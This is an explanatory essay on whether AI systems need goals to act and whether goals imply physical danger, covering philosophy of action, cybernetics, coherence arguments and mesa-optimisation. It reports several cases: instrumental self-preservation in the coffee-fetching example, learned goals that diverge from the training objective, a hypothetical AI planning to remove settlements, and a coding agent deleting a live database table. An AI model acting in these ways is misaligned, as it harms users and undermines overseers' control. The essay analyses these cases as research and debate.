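# Whether an AI needs goals to act, and whether having goals means it can cause physical harm

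## The argument and the terms it uses

People in AI safety, the field that studies how artificial intelligence could cause harm and how to prevent it, have long disagreed about whether a machine needs goals to be dangerous. Often, one person argues that an AI has no desires. Nobody gave it hunger, fear or ambition, so it will do nothing by itself and so threatens nobody. The other answers that desire is irrelevant, because anything that pursues an objective has to change something in the world to reach it. That requires moving matter, which can kill people.

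*Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, a newsletter post, argues that people expect a capable AI to pursue its own goals and preserve itself because every intelligence they have met so far came out of biological evolution. A common reply appeals to instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it reach some other goal. If Anyone Builds It's *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy* gives the example of an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI needs no survival instinct to avoid driving the robot under a truck, because a smashed robot can't fetch coffee. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, whose title states the opposite conclusion, credits the line behind the example, “You can’t fetch coffee if you’re dead,” to the AI researcher Stuart Russell.

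The coffee example starts with a robot that already has the goal of fetching coffee. It explains why a system with one goal might acquire others, but not how the system got its first goal.

In 2022 someone asked an online forum about AI safety why people were so sure that an AI would "want" something. The asker accepted that AI would overtake humans at reasoning and that a careless request could end in disaster. For example, a system told to make everyone happy might cover the universe in smiley faces. But the asker could not see what would drive a system to act when nobody had asked it to.

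The answers disagreed about what kind of question this was. Several people replied that the push from outside is inevitable because people build these systems to get things done. One of them pointed to InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained first to predict text and then to satisfy human raters. On this view, the second stage rewards the system for choosing outputs by their effects, which is most of what wanting is. The same respondent thought a push could also come from the data. A system that learns to predict how people steer a robot through an obstacle course has to predict goal-driven behaviour, and it may end up running goal-driven calculations to do so, even if nobody rewarded it for finishing the course.

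Others rejected the premise or considered it unimportant. One argued that clever people want much the same things as dull ones, so wanting and modelling the world must be separate faculties, and engineers have no reason to build an AI that wants things. Another granted that an AI might want nothing unless asked, but called the point irrelevant in practice because nobody would build a superintelligence and then leave it idle. A third questioned whether anyone held the view under attack, since surely nobody thinks that an unused image generator on a hard disk will develop desires.

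Part of the disagreement was about what "want" and "goal" mean. One respondent was willing to say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, "wanted" to win. Another objected that a toaster makes toast without wanting to, and that it is only meaningful to say a system has a goal if that goal could be swapped for a different one. The asker agreed that a system would do what people asked, and that this was enough of a problem, but still didn't think this amounted to wanting anything.

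### The reply as an argument

The answer about moving matter goes by quickly and runs several claims together. Written out, it looks like this:

1. Whatever acts pursues an objective.
2. Pursuing an objective has physical effects.
3. Physical effects can kill.

Therefore, whatever acts can kill.

This argument is reconstructed from what people say in conversation, so it would be unfair to attribute the wording to any particular author. Published arguments for danger from AI tend to rely on more than an AI having goals. The wiki of AI Impacts, a research group, presents an argument that depends on *which* goals the AI has. According to this argument, useful goals that would not lead to extinction are hard to find, because nobody can write down what any person or group actually wants, while useful goals that would lead to extinction are easy to find. The wiki gives the example of an advanced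 AI whose only goal is to increase one company's revenue, which might serve the company very well for a time.

The numbered argument has no premise about the content of the goal. This makes it attractive, because people who use it don't have to guess what goals future systems will have. It also means that the argument, if it works, applies to every machine that acts. Anyone who accepts all three premises must therefore say that an ordinary thermostat either does not act or can kill.

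Each premise also contains a word that people use in more than one way. Theories of action differ over whether acting requires a goal by definition. Premise 3 could refer to all physical effects or only some. "Physical effect" here means any change in the world outside the computer that a system's output causes, directly or through other machines or people. This includes a driver turning left because of directions on a screen.

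### Goals, policies and planners

Two devices illustrate most of the definitions. The first is the simplest kind of thermostat, a strip made of two metals that expand at different rates. As the room cools, the strip bends until it touches a contact at about 19 degrees, which turns the heating on. As the room warms, the strip bends back and leaves the contact at about 21 degrees, which turns the heating off.

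The second is a route-finding program. It holds a map as a network of junctions, with a travel time for each road between them, and it takes a start and a destination. A standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, works outwards from the start:

- It gives the start a time of zero and every other junction a time of infinity.
- It picks the junction with the smallest time among those it has not yet dealt with.
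- For each road leading out of that junction, it adds the road's travel time to the junction's own. If the sum beats the best time so far for the junction at the far end, the sum replaces it.
- It repeats the last two steps until the destination is the junction it picks, and then reads the quickest route backwards.

A related method, A\*, adds the time taken to reach each junction to an estimate of the time remaining, so the search explores promising directions first.

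A **goal**, or objective, is an outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about and that helps to explain the behaviour. The thermostat tends both to keep the room near 20 degrees and to click, but only the temperature helps to explain why the heating comes on when it does. *Goal-Directedness*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's glossary, gives a narrower definition, “a world-state that an agent tries to achieve”, but this depends on what counts as trying.

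Behaviour is **goal-directed** when it keeps heading for the same outcome even if circumstances change or obstacles appear. For example, a thermostat keeps the heating on for longer if someone opens a window, and a navigation program works out a new route to the same place if the driver misses a turning.

The program stores its destination in memory, and changing that entry makes it plan a journey to somewhere else. This is an **explicit goal**, one that the system represents internally and uses to choose between possible actions. In the thermostat, only the way the metal strip bends stands for 20 degrees. This is an **implicit goal**, one that the system's behaviour reliably serves although the system holds no separate representation of it. LessWrong also places simple reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards, in this class, because they may go straight from the state of their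 surroundings to an action without representing an end state. A digital thermostat that stores the number 20 and compares each reading with it is harder to classify, because it represents its target but never works out what switching the heating on would lead to.

A **policy** is the rule, learned or written, that determines what a system does given what it observes, or *action* = π(*observation*). The thermostat's policy is to switch on below 19, switch off above 21, and change nothing in between. A **planner** is a system that predicts the results of several possible actions and picks among them by a stated measure, such as total travel time in the route-finding program. Every planner has a policy, since it does something in each situation, but many policies involve no planning. Suppose someone runs the route-finding program from every junction in a city to the hospital and writes down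 only the first turn of each route. The resulting table will guide a driver to the hospital from any junction, by a route as fast as the program's, though it contains no destination and compares no routes. If the city then closes a road, the planner will find another route once it is given that information, while the table will keep sending drivers to the closed road. With a large learned system, nobody can tell which of the two it resembles just by looking at it.

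A **training objective** is the score that a learning process improves. Neither device has one, because engineers wrote or built the whole of each. But a company might train a neural network to suggest routes by repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers to reduce the minutes its suggestions waste. Wasted minutes would then be the training objective. The training software uses this score, but the finished network need not contain it or have improving it as a goal. The network may have picked up a habit that scored well in training, such as preferring motorways, and may stick to it in a city where the motorways are always jammed.

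Many writers on AI risk use a stricter definition of "agent" that neither device meets. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes agents, roughly, as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. The route-finding program is not an agent in this sense because its goal concerns only the map, and it stops once it has returned a list of roads, whether or not anybody drives them. The paper says it is debated whether a system with enough cognitive ability *must* be an agent in this sense. AISafety.info's *AI may pursue goals*, an introduction for newcomers, similarly distinguishes tools, which take broad directions from people and fill in the details, from agents, which seek some futures over others and adapt as circumstances change. It describes AI systems as unlikely to remain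 only tools.

### Whether AI systems have goals of their own

These definitions don't mention feeling, and writers who use the terms often point this out. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to the objection that penalties work on people through desire, fear and pain, which AI agents lack. It answers that agents are goal-oriented in that they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and that it uses “want” in a “purely behaviorist sense”, only to describe behavior. Cold Takes' *Why Would AI Aim to Defeat Humanity?* also describes AI systems as “aiming” at states of the world, and concedes that this language often sounds like treating the machine as a person.

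Some experts dispute that AI has goals of its own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts anonymously give ratings and reasons over several rounds and can revise them after seeing what the others wrote. The study asked 272 experts about 24 risks between September and November 2025. One of the risks was “AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values”. According to a summary circulated to the panel, some participants objected that AI lacks true goals or sentience, and one attributed the harm to “human values imprinted into the model, not because AI has its own goals.”

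Another expert called this reading inflexibly anthropomorphic. The expert argued that even a model that merely imitates language can take actions no human intended, and that this is reason enough to describe it as pursuing a goal. The example was a story then circulating on social media about a coding agent that had deleted a table from a company's live database. The expert interpreted the deletion as a step in a checklist the agent had written to complete a larger task for its user. On this interpretation, the step was the agent's goal, conflicted with the user's goal, and caused perhaps a few thousand dollars in damage. The expert added that the same mistake in an aviation authority's passenger records would cause mayhem.

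These comments do not show how opinion divides, because Saeri and colleagues published a selection of them without counting who took which side, and the sceptical remark appears only as a quotation in a machine-written summary. They do show that people who assess AI risk for a living still disagreed in late 2025 about whether the word “goal” applies. The two sides may be closer than they sound, since both accept that the systems do harm, and the study's description of the risk includes AI systems “acting in conflict” with human goals, a phrase that would cover systems with implicit goals as well as explicit ones.

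### What “can kill” may mean

The word "can" in the conclusion of the numbered argument is also ambiguous. It may mean that the harm is physically possible. In this sense a thermostat can kill, because somebody could connect one to a furnace with a blocked flue, and it is hard to think of a device that could not kill under some arrangement.

"Can" may also mean that a system is able to kill in its present setting, with the connections, permissions and users it has now. In this sense, the answer depends on how the system is installed and used. The same metal strip might control a towel rail or an incubator for premature babies. A route-finding program affects what happens on the road only through the people who follow its directions, and a wrong direction is more likely to be fatal in an ambulance than on a shopping trip.

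Or the speaker may mean that the system is *likely* to kill. To support that claim, the speaker would need to specify a period of time and give some evidence about how often things go wrong.

Many writers on AI catastrophe try to keep such claims separate. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) agree with the second speaker that danger requires neither consciousness nor hostility. But they tie a system's effects to what it can do, what its operators permit, who uses it and what safeguards surround it, all of which are features of the setting. They also warn against treating possible scenarios as established forecasts, since many depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. In their view, evidence for one step towards disaster is not evidence for the other steps. They also point out that "kill" may refer to one person or to everyone, and that an argument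 for extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail for a globally scattered population.

On the claim about likelihood, the Delphi study's panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from misaligned AI by 2030 at 9 per cent if governments and companies take pragmatic precautions, and about 8 percentage points higher if they carry on as they are. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion dollars in losses, even if nobody died, so these figures are not the probability that AI will kill people. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than practised forecasters do, and that disagreement was greater over risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

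## Whether acting requires a goal

Premise 1 is that anything that acts pursues an objective, which means something different depending on how "objective" is defined. Philosophers of mind usually take an objective to be a desire, while engineers have taken it to be a condition that a machine keeps steering towards. Decision theorists mean a number that a system's choices maximize.

### Goals as desires

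Most philosophers hold that an action is behaviour that a belief and a desire together cause and explain, a standard theory they trace to David Hume. For example, a man takes an umbrella because he wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. The belief alone would not move him, since someone who likes getting wet could share it and leave the umbrella at home. If the man's arm jerks in a spasm and knocks the umbrella off its hook, he hasn't acted, because no belief and desire caused the movement.

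Jebari and Lundborg, in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, compare beliefs to a map and desires to the places a traveller wants to reach. They also say the two have opposite "directions of fit". Someone who believes it is raining when the sky is clear is mistaken, but someone who wishes for rain then is not, and the wish is satisfied only if it rains.

Premise 1 is true on this theory, but only because the theory's definition of "act" includes a desire. Whether a machine can act then depends on whether it can have beliefs and desires, and philosophers disagree about how much that requires.

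Lynne Rudder Baker (1981), in *Why Computers Can't Act*, set the bar higher than any computer could reach. Her argument goes like this:

- An agent must be able to form intentions.
- Forming intentions takes a first-person perspective that nobody can reduce to anything else.
- Machines lack such a perspective.

Therefore, machines are not agents.

Baker treats it as a matter of definition that acting requires intentions. She adopts the philosopher Hector-Neri Castañeda's view that to intend is to be disposed to think and endorse thoughts of the form "I shall do A", though the thinker need not put them into words.

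The "I" in that thought requires a first-person perspective. In Baker's example, kidnappers hit a multimillionaire named J. Johnson on the head, and he forgets who he is. While scraping a living on a farm, he reads about the missing millionaire and believes that J. Johnson is rich, but not that he himself is. Then he wins the lottery and reads that Johnson's businesses have collapsed, so he believes that he is rich and that J. Johnson is poor. Since he can believe "I am rich" without believing "J. Johnson is rich", and the reverse, "I" isn't just another name for Johnson. An intention has to include this "I" thought. If Jones thinks of going home only as something a certain man will do, and doesn't realize he is that man, he may never get up and leave.

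Baker argues that computers lack this perspective because they can make a mistake that people can't. When Smith says "I have heartburn", she may be wrong about the heartburn, which could be a heart attack, but she can't have mistaken somebody else for herself. Baker imagines a computer, Q, that does make this kind of mistake. It answers correctly when a question calls for a reply about "Q" or about another computer, "R", but answers as though it were R whenever the reply calls for "I". She concludes that, for Q, "I" works only as a name.

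Baker also thinks no programmer could supply what is missing, because programs apply rules to separate items of data, and no rule leads from facts about a person to the thought "that person is me." Oedipus knew that somebody had killed Laius at a crossroads and that he himself had killed a man at a crossroads, but he didn't conclude that he was Laius's killer. Baker infers that a computer can't lie, because lying takes an intent to deceive, and that it can't be malevolent or even ask a question.

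In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) grants that nobody knows how to program self-consciousness, but denies that having intentions requires it. He prefers the philosopher Donald Davidson's account, on which someone does A with the intention of doing B if she is in favour of doing B, believes that by doing A she will do B, and does A because of that attitude and belief.

The belief and desire have to cause what happens in the right way. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London", meaning to reach London in England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England. Smith's belief and desire led him to board, but he ends up where he wanted to be only by accident.

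Davidson's account doesn't require an agent to think "I". The agent's belief does have to be about itself, but Berkich argues that a machine could represent itself without being conscious of itself. He adds that Baker's requirement would be too strict even for people, since a caveman fleeing a sabre-toothed tiger would lose time if he had to think "I shall climb this tree" before climbing it. This second argument is weaker because Baker describes intending as a disposition, and a person can be disposed to think something without stopping to think it.

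Berkich also considers Baker's picture of programming too narrow. He compares it to a wind-up toy car whose route depends on the notches someone cut in a plastic disk. A machine with sensors can pick up information that no programmer gave it, and a machine that learns can, in effect, recut its own disk. Mission control told the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity where to go, but the rovers built maps and chose their own routes around obstacles and slopes. Berkich calls this "intention-formation of the crudest sort" and admits that someone still has to show that a computer can have attitudes such as beliefs.

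According to Berkich, Baker later moved closer to his view. She accepted that a dog can want a bone, know where it is and dig there, all from its own point of view and without any concept of itself. She counted this as a minimal kind of agency.

A reader can judge premise 1 without choosing between Baker and Berkich. Denying that machines act changes only how people describe their behaviour, not the behaviour or its effects. A rover drives round the same rock whether or not its driving counts as action. Even if a computer can't lie or be malevolent, it can still print a false sentence that somebody believes, or open the wrong valve. On Baker's definition, the numbered argument doesn't apply to machines at all, because it concerns only things that act. That doesn't support the view that AI is harmless because it wants nothing, since a machine can cause harm without acting in Baker's sense.

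Robin K. Hill, in *Communications of the ACM*, also denies that machines want anything, but does not conclude that they are safe. Hill looks for wanting in a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which consists of symbols, states and a table of rules for moving between them. The model can contain a goal, but Hill finds nothing in it that would produce one nobody had put in. Hill still accepts that the goals programmers put in carry plenty of risk. Hill also distinguishes two meanings of an AI "going rogue". It might turn against humanity, or it might start producing undesirable output that its programmers never anticipated, and wanting matters only to the first.

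Jebari and Lundborg require far less than Baker does. On their account, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, and it doesn't need to feel anything. They even count a thermostat as a very specialised agent, whose thermometer represents the world and whose instruction serves as its desire. But they argue that a *general* agent, one that can act in many kinds of situation, needs what they call productive desires. A desire is productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour across diverse situations.

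A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it creates a new desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any human, has only the desire to arrange pieces on a digital board into a winning position. Jebari and Lundborg point out that if it wanted to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

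Jebari and Lundborg conclude that a specialised system can't become a general agent just by getting smarter. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window, but looking won't make them want rain. New desires have to come from existing desires or from outside. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can yield a desire to move a pawn, but never a desire to make paper clips. Jebari and Lundborg direct this argument against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from powerful search processes.

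Their argument is narrower than it seems because so much can count as outside influence. They accept that natural selection, starting with specialised organisms, gave animals broad desires, and they treat selection as a kind of programmer. A company that trains a neural network also influences it from outside. The argument therefore gives a reason to doubt that a finished chess program will develop a desire for paper clips by itself, but training on many kinds of task might still produce a system with broad desires that nobody intended.

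Jebari and Lundborg discuss a machine whose makers mistake it for a specialised one. They imagine an AI that makes pig iron from iron ore. As it learns more, it discovers ore under human settlements and plans to remove the settlements. Jebari and Lundborg doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but leave their full argument for this to other work.

Acting requires much less than being a general agent does. A robot vacuum cleaner can get around a floor by following instructions as simple as changing direction when it bumps into something. If following such an instruction counts as having a desire, premise 1 is easy to satisfy, but we can infer little from it about what a machine will do next.

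### Goals as conditions that a machine steers towards

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, according to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing a gap between the present state and an intended one.

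With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow turned this into a definition of purposeful behaviour in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They considered only an object's inputs and outputs, and ignored how it works inside. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and called it active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, which they defined as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

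One of their examples is a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism. Suppose it measures the angle between its own heading and the direction of a ship. If the ship lies 10 degrees to the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left, and the correction shrinks as the angle does. If the ship swings away, the angle grows and the torpedo turns again. This is negative feedback, in which the remaining error controls the behaviour that reduces it.

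The corrections must not be too strong. A torpedo that turned too hard would overshoot, then overshoot further the other way, and finally miss. Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised the same growing swings in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps to control movement. These patients spill a glass of water while lifting it to their mouths.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. People design roulette wheels specifically not to aim at any result. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands aren't heading for any final position. A gun works the same way whether its owner aims it or fires at random.

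On this account, premise 1 is false if "acting" means only active behaviour. A clock runs on energy stored in its own spring but has no goal. The gun has no goals either but is still dangerous, which is a problem for the view that danger must come from a machine's own goals.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step of Rosenblueth and colleagues' argument. He argued that if behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, then an object that stays still while others move around it is behaving. He also objected that they never defined "correlation", which ordinarily means only that two things are related in some way. And he doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without implicitly relying on human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener complained in their reply, *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*,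 that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper.

When a clock's spring runs down at ten past four, the clock has reached a final condition in a definite relation to the time of day. This is a problem for the definition, which doesn't explain why stopping then was not the clock's goal.

Feedback is a better test of whether something has a goal than the final condition it reaches. If a ship changes course ten times and a torpedo follows it each time, there is good evidence that the torpedo is steering for the ship. If a clock is due to run down at ten past four and someone winds it at four, it keeps running past ten past, which suggests that stopping then was not its goal. An observer who watches only how things end will miss this difference, because it shows up when someone interferes.

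But interfering doesn't settle every question about the torpedo's goal. If the torpedo steers by sound and a noisy decoy draws it away, then it was steering for the noise all along. People said it was steering for "the ship" because its makers wanted to hit the ship.

Jebari and Lundborg likewise deny that the thermostat has any desire about the temperature of the room, because sunlight falling on its thermometer will switch on the air conditioning even when the room is cool enough. This fits Taylor's suspicion about human purposes, since it was people who cared about the room, but it does not show that machines can't have purposes. *The Abilities of Machines* (1981), a dissertation, examined several arguments against purposeful and intelligent machines, including some of Taylor's, and concluded that all of them fail.

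In what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, an observer treats a thing as having beliefs and desires when doing so predicts its behaviour well. Someone playing against a chess program can't follow its calculations, but can predict that it will take an undefended queen by assuming that it wants to win. Jebari and Lundborg adopt this as their test for agency, which is why they can count even thermostats as agents. Baker thought that the intentional stance missed a difference between machines and people, because describing a machine in terms of beliefs and desires is only a convenience, while understanding a person requires it.

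If a program has a goal, assuming that goal should predict what it does in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposes this test in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. He compares two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly, one by searching through the possible moves and the other by looking up each position in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program is still unbeatable, but the table loses to any sensible opponent. Assuming that a program "wants to win" therefore predicts what the searching program does under the new rules, but not what the table does. The table still makes moves, so something can act without having a goal.

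Shah warns that people may attribute goals to a system because they don't understand it well enough to predict its behavior any other way. In that case, they should be much less confident when they use those goals to predict how the system would behave in extreme circumstances.

### Goals as utility functions

The most exact sense of "goal" comes from decision theory, in which a utility function gives a number to each possible outcome. For each action, a system that maximises expected utility multiplies each outcome's number by the probability that the action leads to that outcome, then adds up the products. It takes the action with the highest total.

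Theorists defend this way of choosing with *coherence arguments*, according to which anyone who chooses differently could switch to a strategy that never does worse and sometimes does better. For example, suppose a woman with a cup of tea would pay a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa, and another to swap cocoa for tea. After three swaps, she has her tea back and is three pennies poorer.

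Shah (2018) showed in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that an AI can maximise expected utility without having a goal, because any behaviour maximises *some* utility function, and such a function is easy to construct. Some people argue that a very intelligent AI would correct any waste that humans could notice, and so would maximise expected utility. Even if it did, it would not follow that the AI has a goal.

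Let *h* be a history, meaning everything that has happened up to some moment, including what the system has done. Let π(*h*) be the action that its policy selects after that history. Now score every action *a* that the system might take after *h*:

U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if *a* = π(*h*), and 0 otherwise.

The system always does what its policy π selects, so it earns 1 at every step and *n* over *n* steps. This is the maximum, because no step can earn more than 1, and a system that departs from π even once earns less. The system therefore maximises U, whatever π is.

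One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. Suppose it twitches left, then right, then left again, regardless of what happens around it. The function U gives 1 for each twitch that matches this sequence and 0 for anything else. The twitching robot maximises U with a score of 3, while a robot that fetched coffee instead would score 0.

Premise 1 is now true of everything that acts, but it is uninformative. U is only the robot's policy in another notation, so someone must already know what the robot will do in every situation to write U down, and can't use it to predict anything new. By contrast, someone who knows that a route-finding program's destination is the hospital can predict that it will find another route when a road closes.

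In this sense, "whatever acts pursues an objective" means only that whatever acts does what it does. This does not imply that a machine will gather resources or resist being switched off, since the robot fully achieves its "objective" by twitching. Shah points out that if merely having a utility function were a reason for alarm, every possible behaviour would lead to catastrophe. An argument changes the meaning of "objective" if it establishes that machines have objectives in this sense and then warns about what they will do to achieve them.

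The construction depends on scoring whole histories. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. This is coherent because the traveller wanted to spend some time in Paris, though the money would be wasted if only the final location counted. Utility functions that score only snapshots of the world, regardless of how it got there, are more restrictive. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI would have one, and thinks they leave out things people care about.

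Shah argues that a twitching robot need not be stupid, because it could contain an excellent model of how the world works and how to change it, with no connection between that model and its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but this is a claim about what people build, and so is the claim that hard tasks call for goals. Neither claim follows from what it means to act or to be intelligent.

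Shah makes an exception for systems that store a utility function and use it to choose actions, which would probably be goal-directed most of the time. A function that a system can store must be fairly simple, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behaviour.

### Whether coherence pushes systems towards goals

Grace, who writes for AI Impacts, accepts Shah's construction but thinks people conclude too much from it. Coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but it may make some kinds more likely than others.

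She argues that an observer can't tell whether a system is coherent from its behaviour alone, because coherence also depends on what the system is like inside. She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It then agrees to a 7-dollar membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a 1-dollar discount for restricting the user to evenings. The user now pays 6 dollars a week for something no better than the original 5-dollar membership.

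If the program actually weighs gym access against money, and gives them inconsistent weights in different comparisons, then it is wasting money by its own standards. It therefore has a reason to change, even though someone could invent a utility function that makes this sequence ideal.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is happy to stay parked. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second will probably drive off once that couple settles the argument.

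The pressure to settle such conflicts could come from the system itself, if it can notice them and change its own preferences. It could also come from makers who correct or select systems, or from competition with systems that waste less. Grace expects the new preferences to resemble the old ones. If a system treats a red ball as worth anything between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on about twelve than to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. It would then want much the same things as before, but pursue them more forcefully because it would no longer work against itself. She thinks very few systems would end up like the twitching robot this way.

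She presents all this as a guess about tendencies and admits she doesn't know how strong they are. Humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also says the arguments don't obviously apply to a creature with nothing like preferences, although its makers' preferences might exert a similar force.

Grace is right that "possible" doesn't mean "equally likely", and her reply weakens the twitching robot as evidence about the machines people will build. But the internal force she describes starts from conflicting preferences. It could make a vague goal more precise, but it doesn't explain how a system without preferences would get its first one.

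For a thermostat or a lookup table, the pressure to become more goal-directed would have to come from outside, and owners have other ways to stop losing money. The gym user could make the assistant ask before it spends anything, which would end the waste without making the assistant more goal-directed. Grace's argument therefore can't show that acting requires a goal. It gives some reason to expect that machines that already have something like preferences will become more goal-directed, if they or their makers notice conflicts between those preferences and choose to resolve them that way.

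## How to tell an explicit goal from an implicit one

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a 2011 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, writing as Yvain, describes an imaginary robot with a camera and a laser. The robot is programmed only to roll forward, sweep its camera across the scene, measure how blue the image is and, if the blue passes a threshold, stop and fire its laser at the blue part before rolling on.

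Anyone who watched the robot for an afternoon would say it was trying to get rid of blue things. Perhaps surgeons built it to burn away cancer cells marked with a blue dye, or a security agency built it to attack terrorists in blue uniforms. Assuming it has such a goal would also let an observer correctly predict what it does, such as shooting a blue chair that someone puts in its path.

Alexander then imagines fitting a colour-inverting lens over the camera, so that yellow things look blue and blue things look yellow. The robot now ignores blue chairs and shoots yellow ones. It doesn't stop anyone from fitting the lens or correct for it afterwards, because nothing in its program deals with lenses. Similarly, when a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object, the robot shoots at the hologram without effect and leaves the projector alone.

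A lens could also fool a system that was trying to destroy blue things, if the system didn't know about the lens. So Alexander gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence and teaches the module how holograms work. The robot behaves exactly as before. The module can work out that the robot is shooting the wrong things, but the robot's program has no step that uses this knowledge. Alexander calls the robot "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". The people who built it had the goal of getting rid of blue things.

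In the comments on the post, a reader named Richard objected that explaining how a goal works doesn't show that the goal isn't there. He compared the robot to a control system such as a thermostat. In his comparison, the robot controls the number of blue objects, its target is zero, and it fires whenever the number is higher. Alexander answered that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He also thought that a genuine goal would persist when the context changed, so a robot with the goal of killing terrorists would try to stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars.

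Both can be right about the program. In ordinary rooms, the robot's behaviour reliably helps remove blue objects, so it has an implicit goal there. It has no explicit goal, because it doesn't represent that outcome or compare actions by whether they would bring it about. But Alexander's test with the hacker is too strict, because the route-finding program has an explicit goal even though anyone can change it.

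Another reader, Wei Dai, imagined a robot that plans but behaves just like Alexander's. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and gives blue cells a negative score. This robot has an explicit goal, yet it would shoot the same holograms and, through the lens, the same yellow chairs, because its model doesn't include lenses or projectors. So even a clever trick may not show whether a system represents its goal.

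### Four places to look for an objective

Some arguments about what an AI "wants" arise because people are looking for the objective in different places. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give an example that helps to separate them. Suppose a company trains a neural network to find its way through mazes to a door, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. An objective might be found in any of these places:

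- The designers' intention is what the people who built the system wanted from it. Here they wanted a network that finds doors.
- The training objective in this case is a score of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise.
- A representation inside the finished network would be an explicit goal. It might be "reach a door" or "reach something red", which earn the same score in every training maze, or the network might contain no such thing.
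- An instruction in the input is a goal that someone gives the system while it is running, such as "take the door on the left".

To test whether the network learned to seek doors or red objects, the company could put it in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If the network heads skilfully for the red objects, it has learned something other than the training objective, even though its training score was perfect. If it gets lost, the company learns little about its goal, because the network may be bad at mazes.

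Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution as a loose analogy. Natural selection favours organisms that pass on their genes, but people mostly don't care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

The objective of Alexander's robot exists only in its designers' minds. Nobody trained it, it stores no goal, and it takes no instructions. A chatbot that runs errands may have objectives in all four places, and they may differ. For example, its makers may want it to be helpful, while its training rewarded answers that raters liked and its user has just asked it to book a flight.

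Hubinger and colleagues also use the term "behavioural objective" for the objective an observer would infer from a system's behaviour. The term describes that behaviour rather than another objective located in the system, and it can be uninformative. They note that even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which is another example of Shah's trivial utility function.

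### Search as the mark of an explicit goal

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score highly on an objective the system explicitly represents. When a learning process produces a network that does this, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective*.

This definition concerns what happens inside a system, not what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Most image classifiers are not optimisers either. Training adjusts them until they make few errors, but the finished network labels an image without searching for anything. Plants are also excluded, because they carry out routines that evolution selected. Alexander's robot and both the metal-strip and digital thermostats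 are excluded too, since none of them compares possible actions.

Wei Dai's robot and the route-finding program are optimisers. The table of first turns isn't, even while it gives the same directions.

Hubinger explained in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, why he would look inside a network. Like Shah's two noughts-and-crosses programs, a network that searches and one that follows rules of thumb can behave identically in training but differently in a new situation, where a mistake could do harm. He added that training favours some kinds of internal mechanism over others, so estimating how often it will produce optimisers requires saying what an optimiser looks like inside.

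But the definition may misclassify some systems. Hubinger and colleagues assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but admit that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for having one. A network might represent an outcome and steer towards it without comparing alternatives one by one.

### Measuring goal-directedness from behaviour

Researchers who can't read a system's internals can still ask how much a supposed goal helps to predict what the system does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a numerical measure of this, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), based on Dennett's intentional stance.

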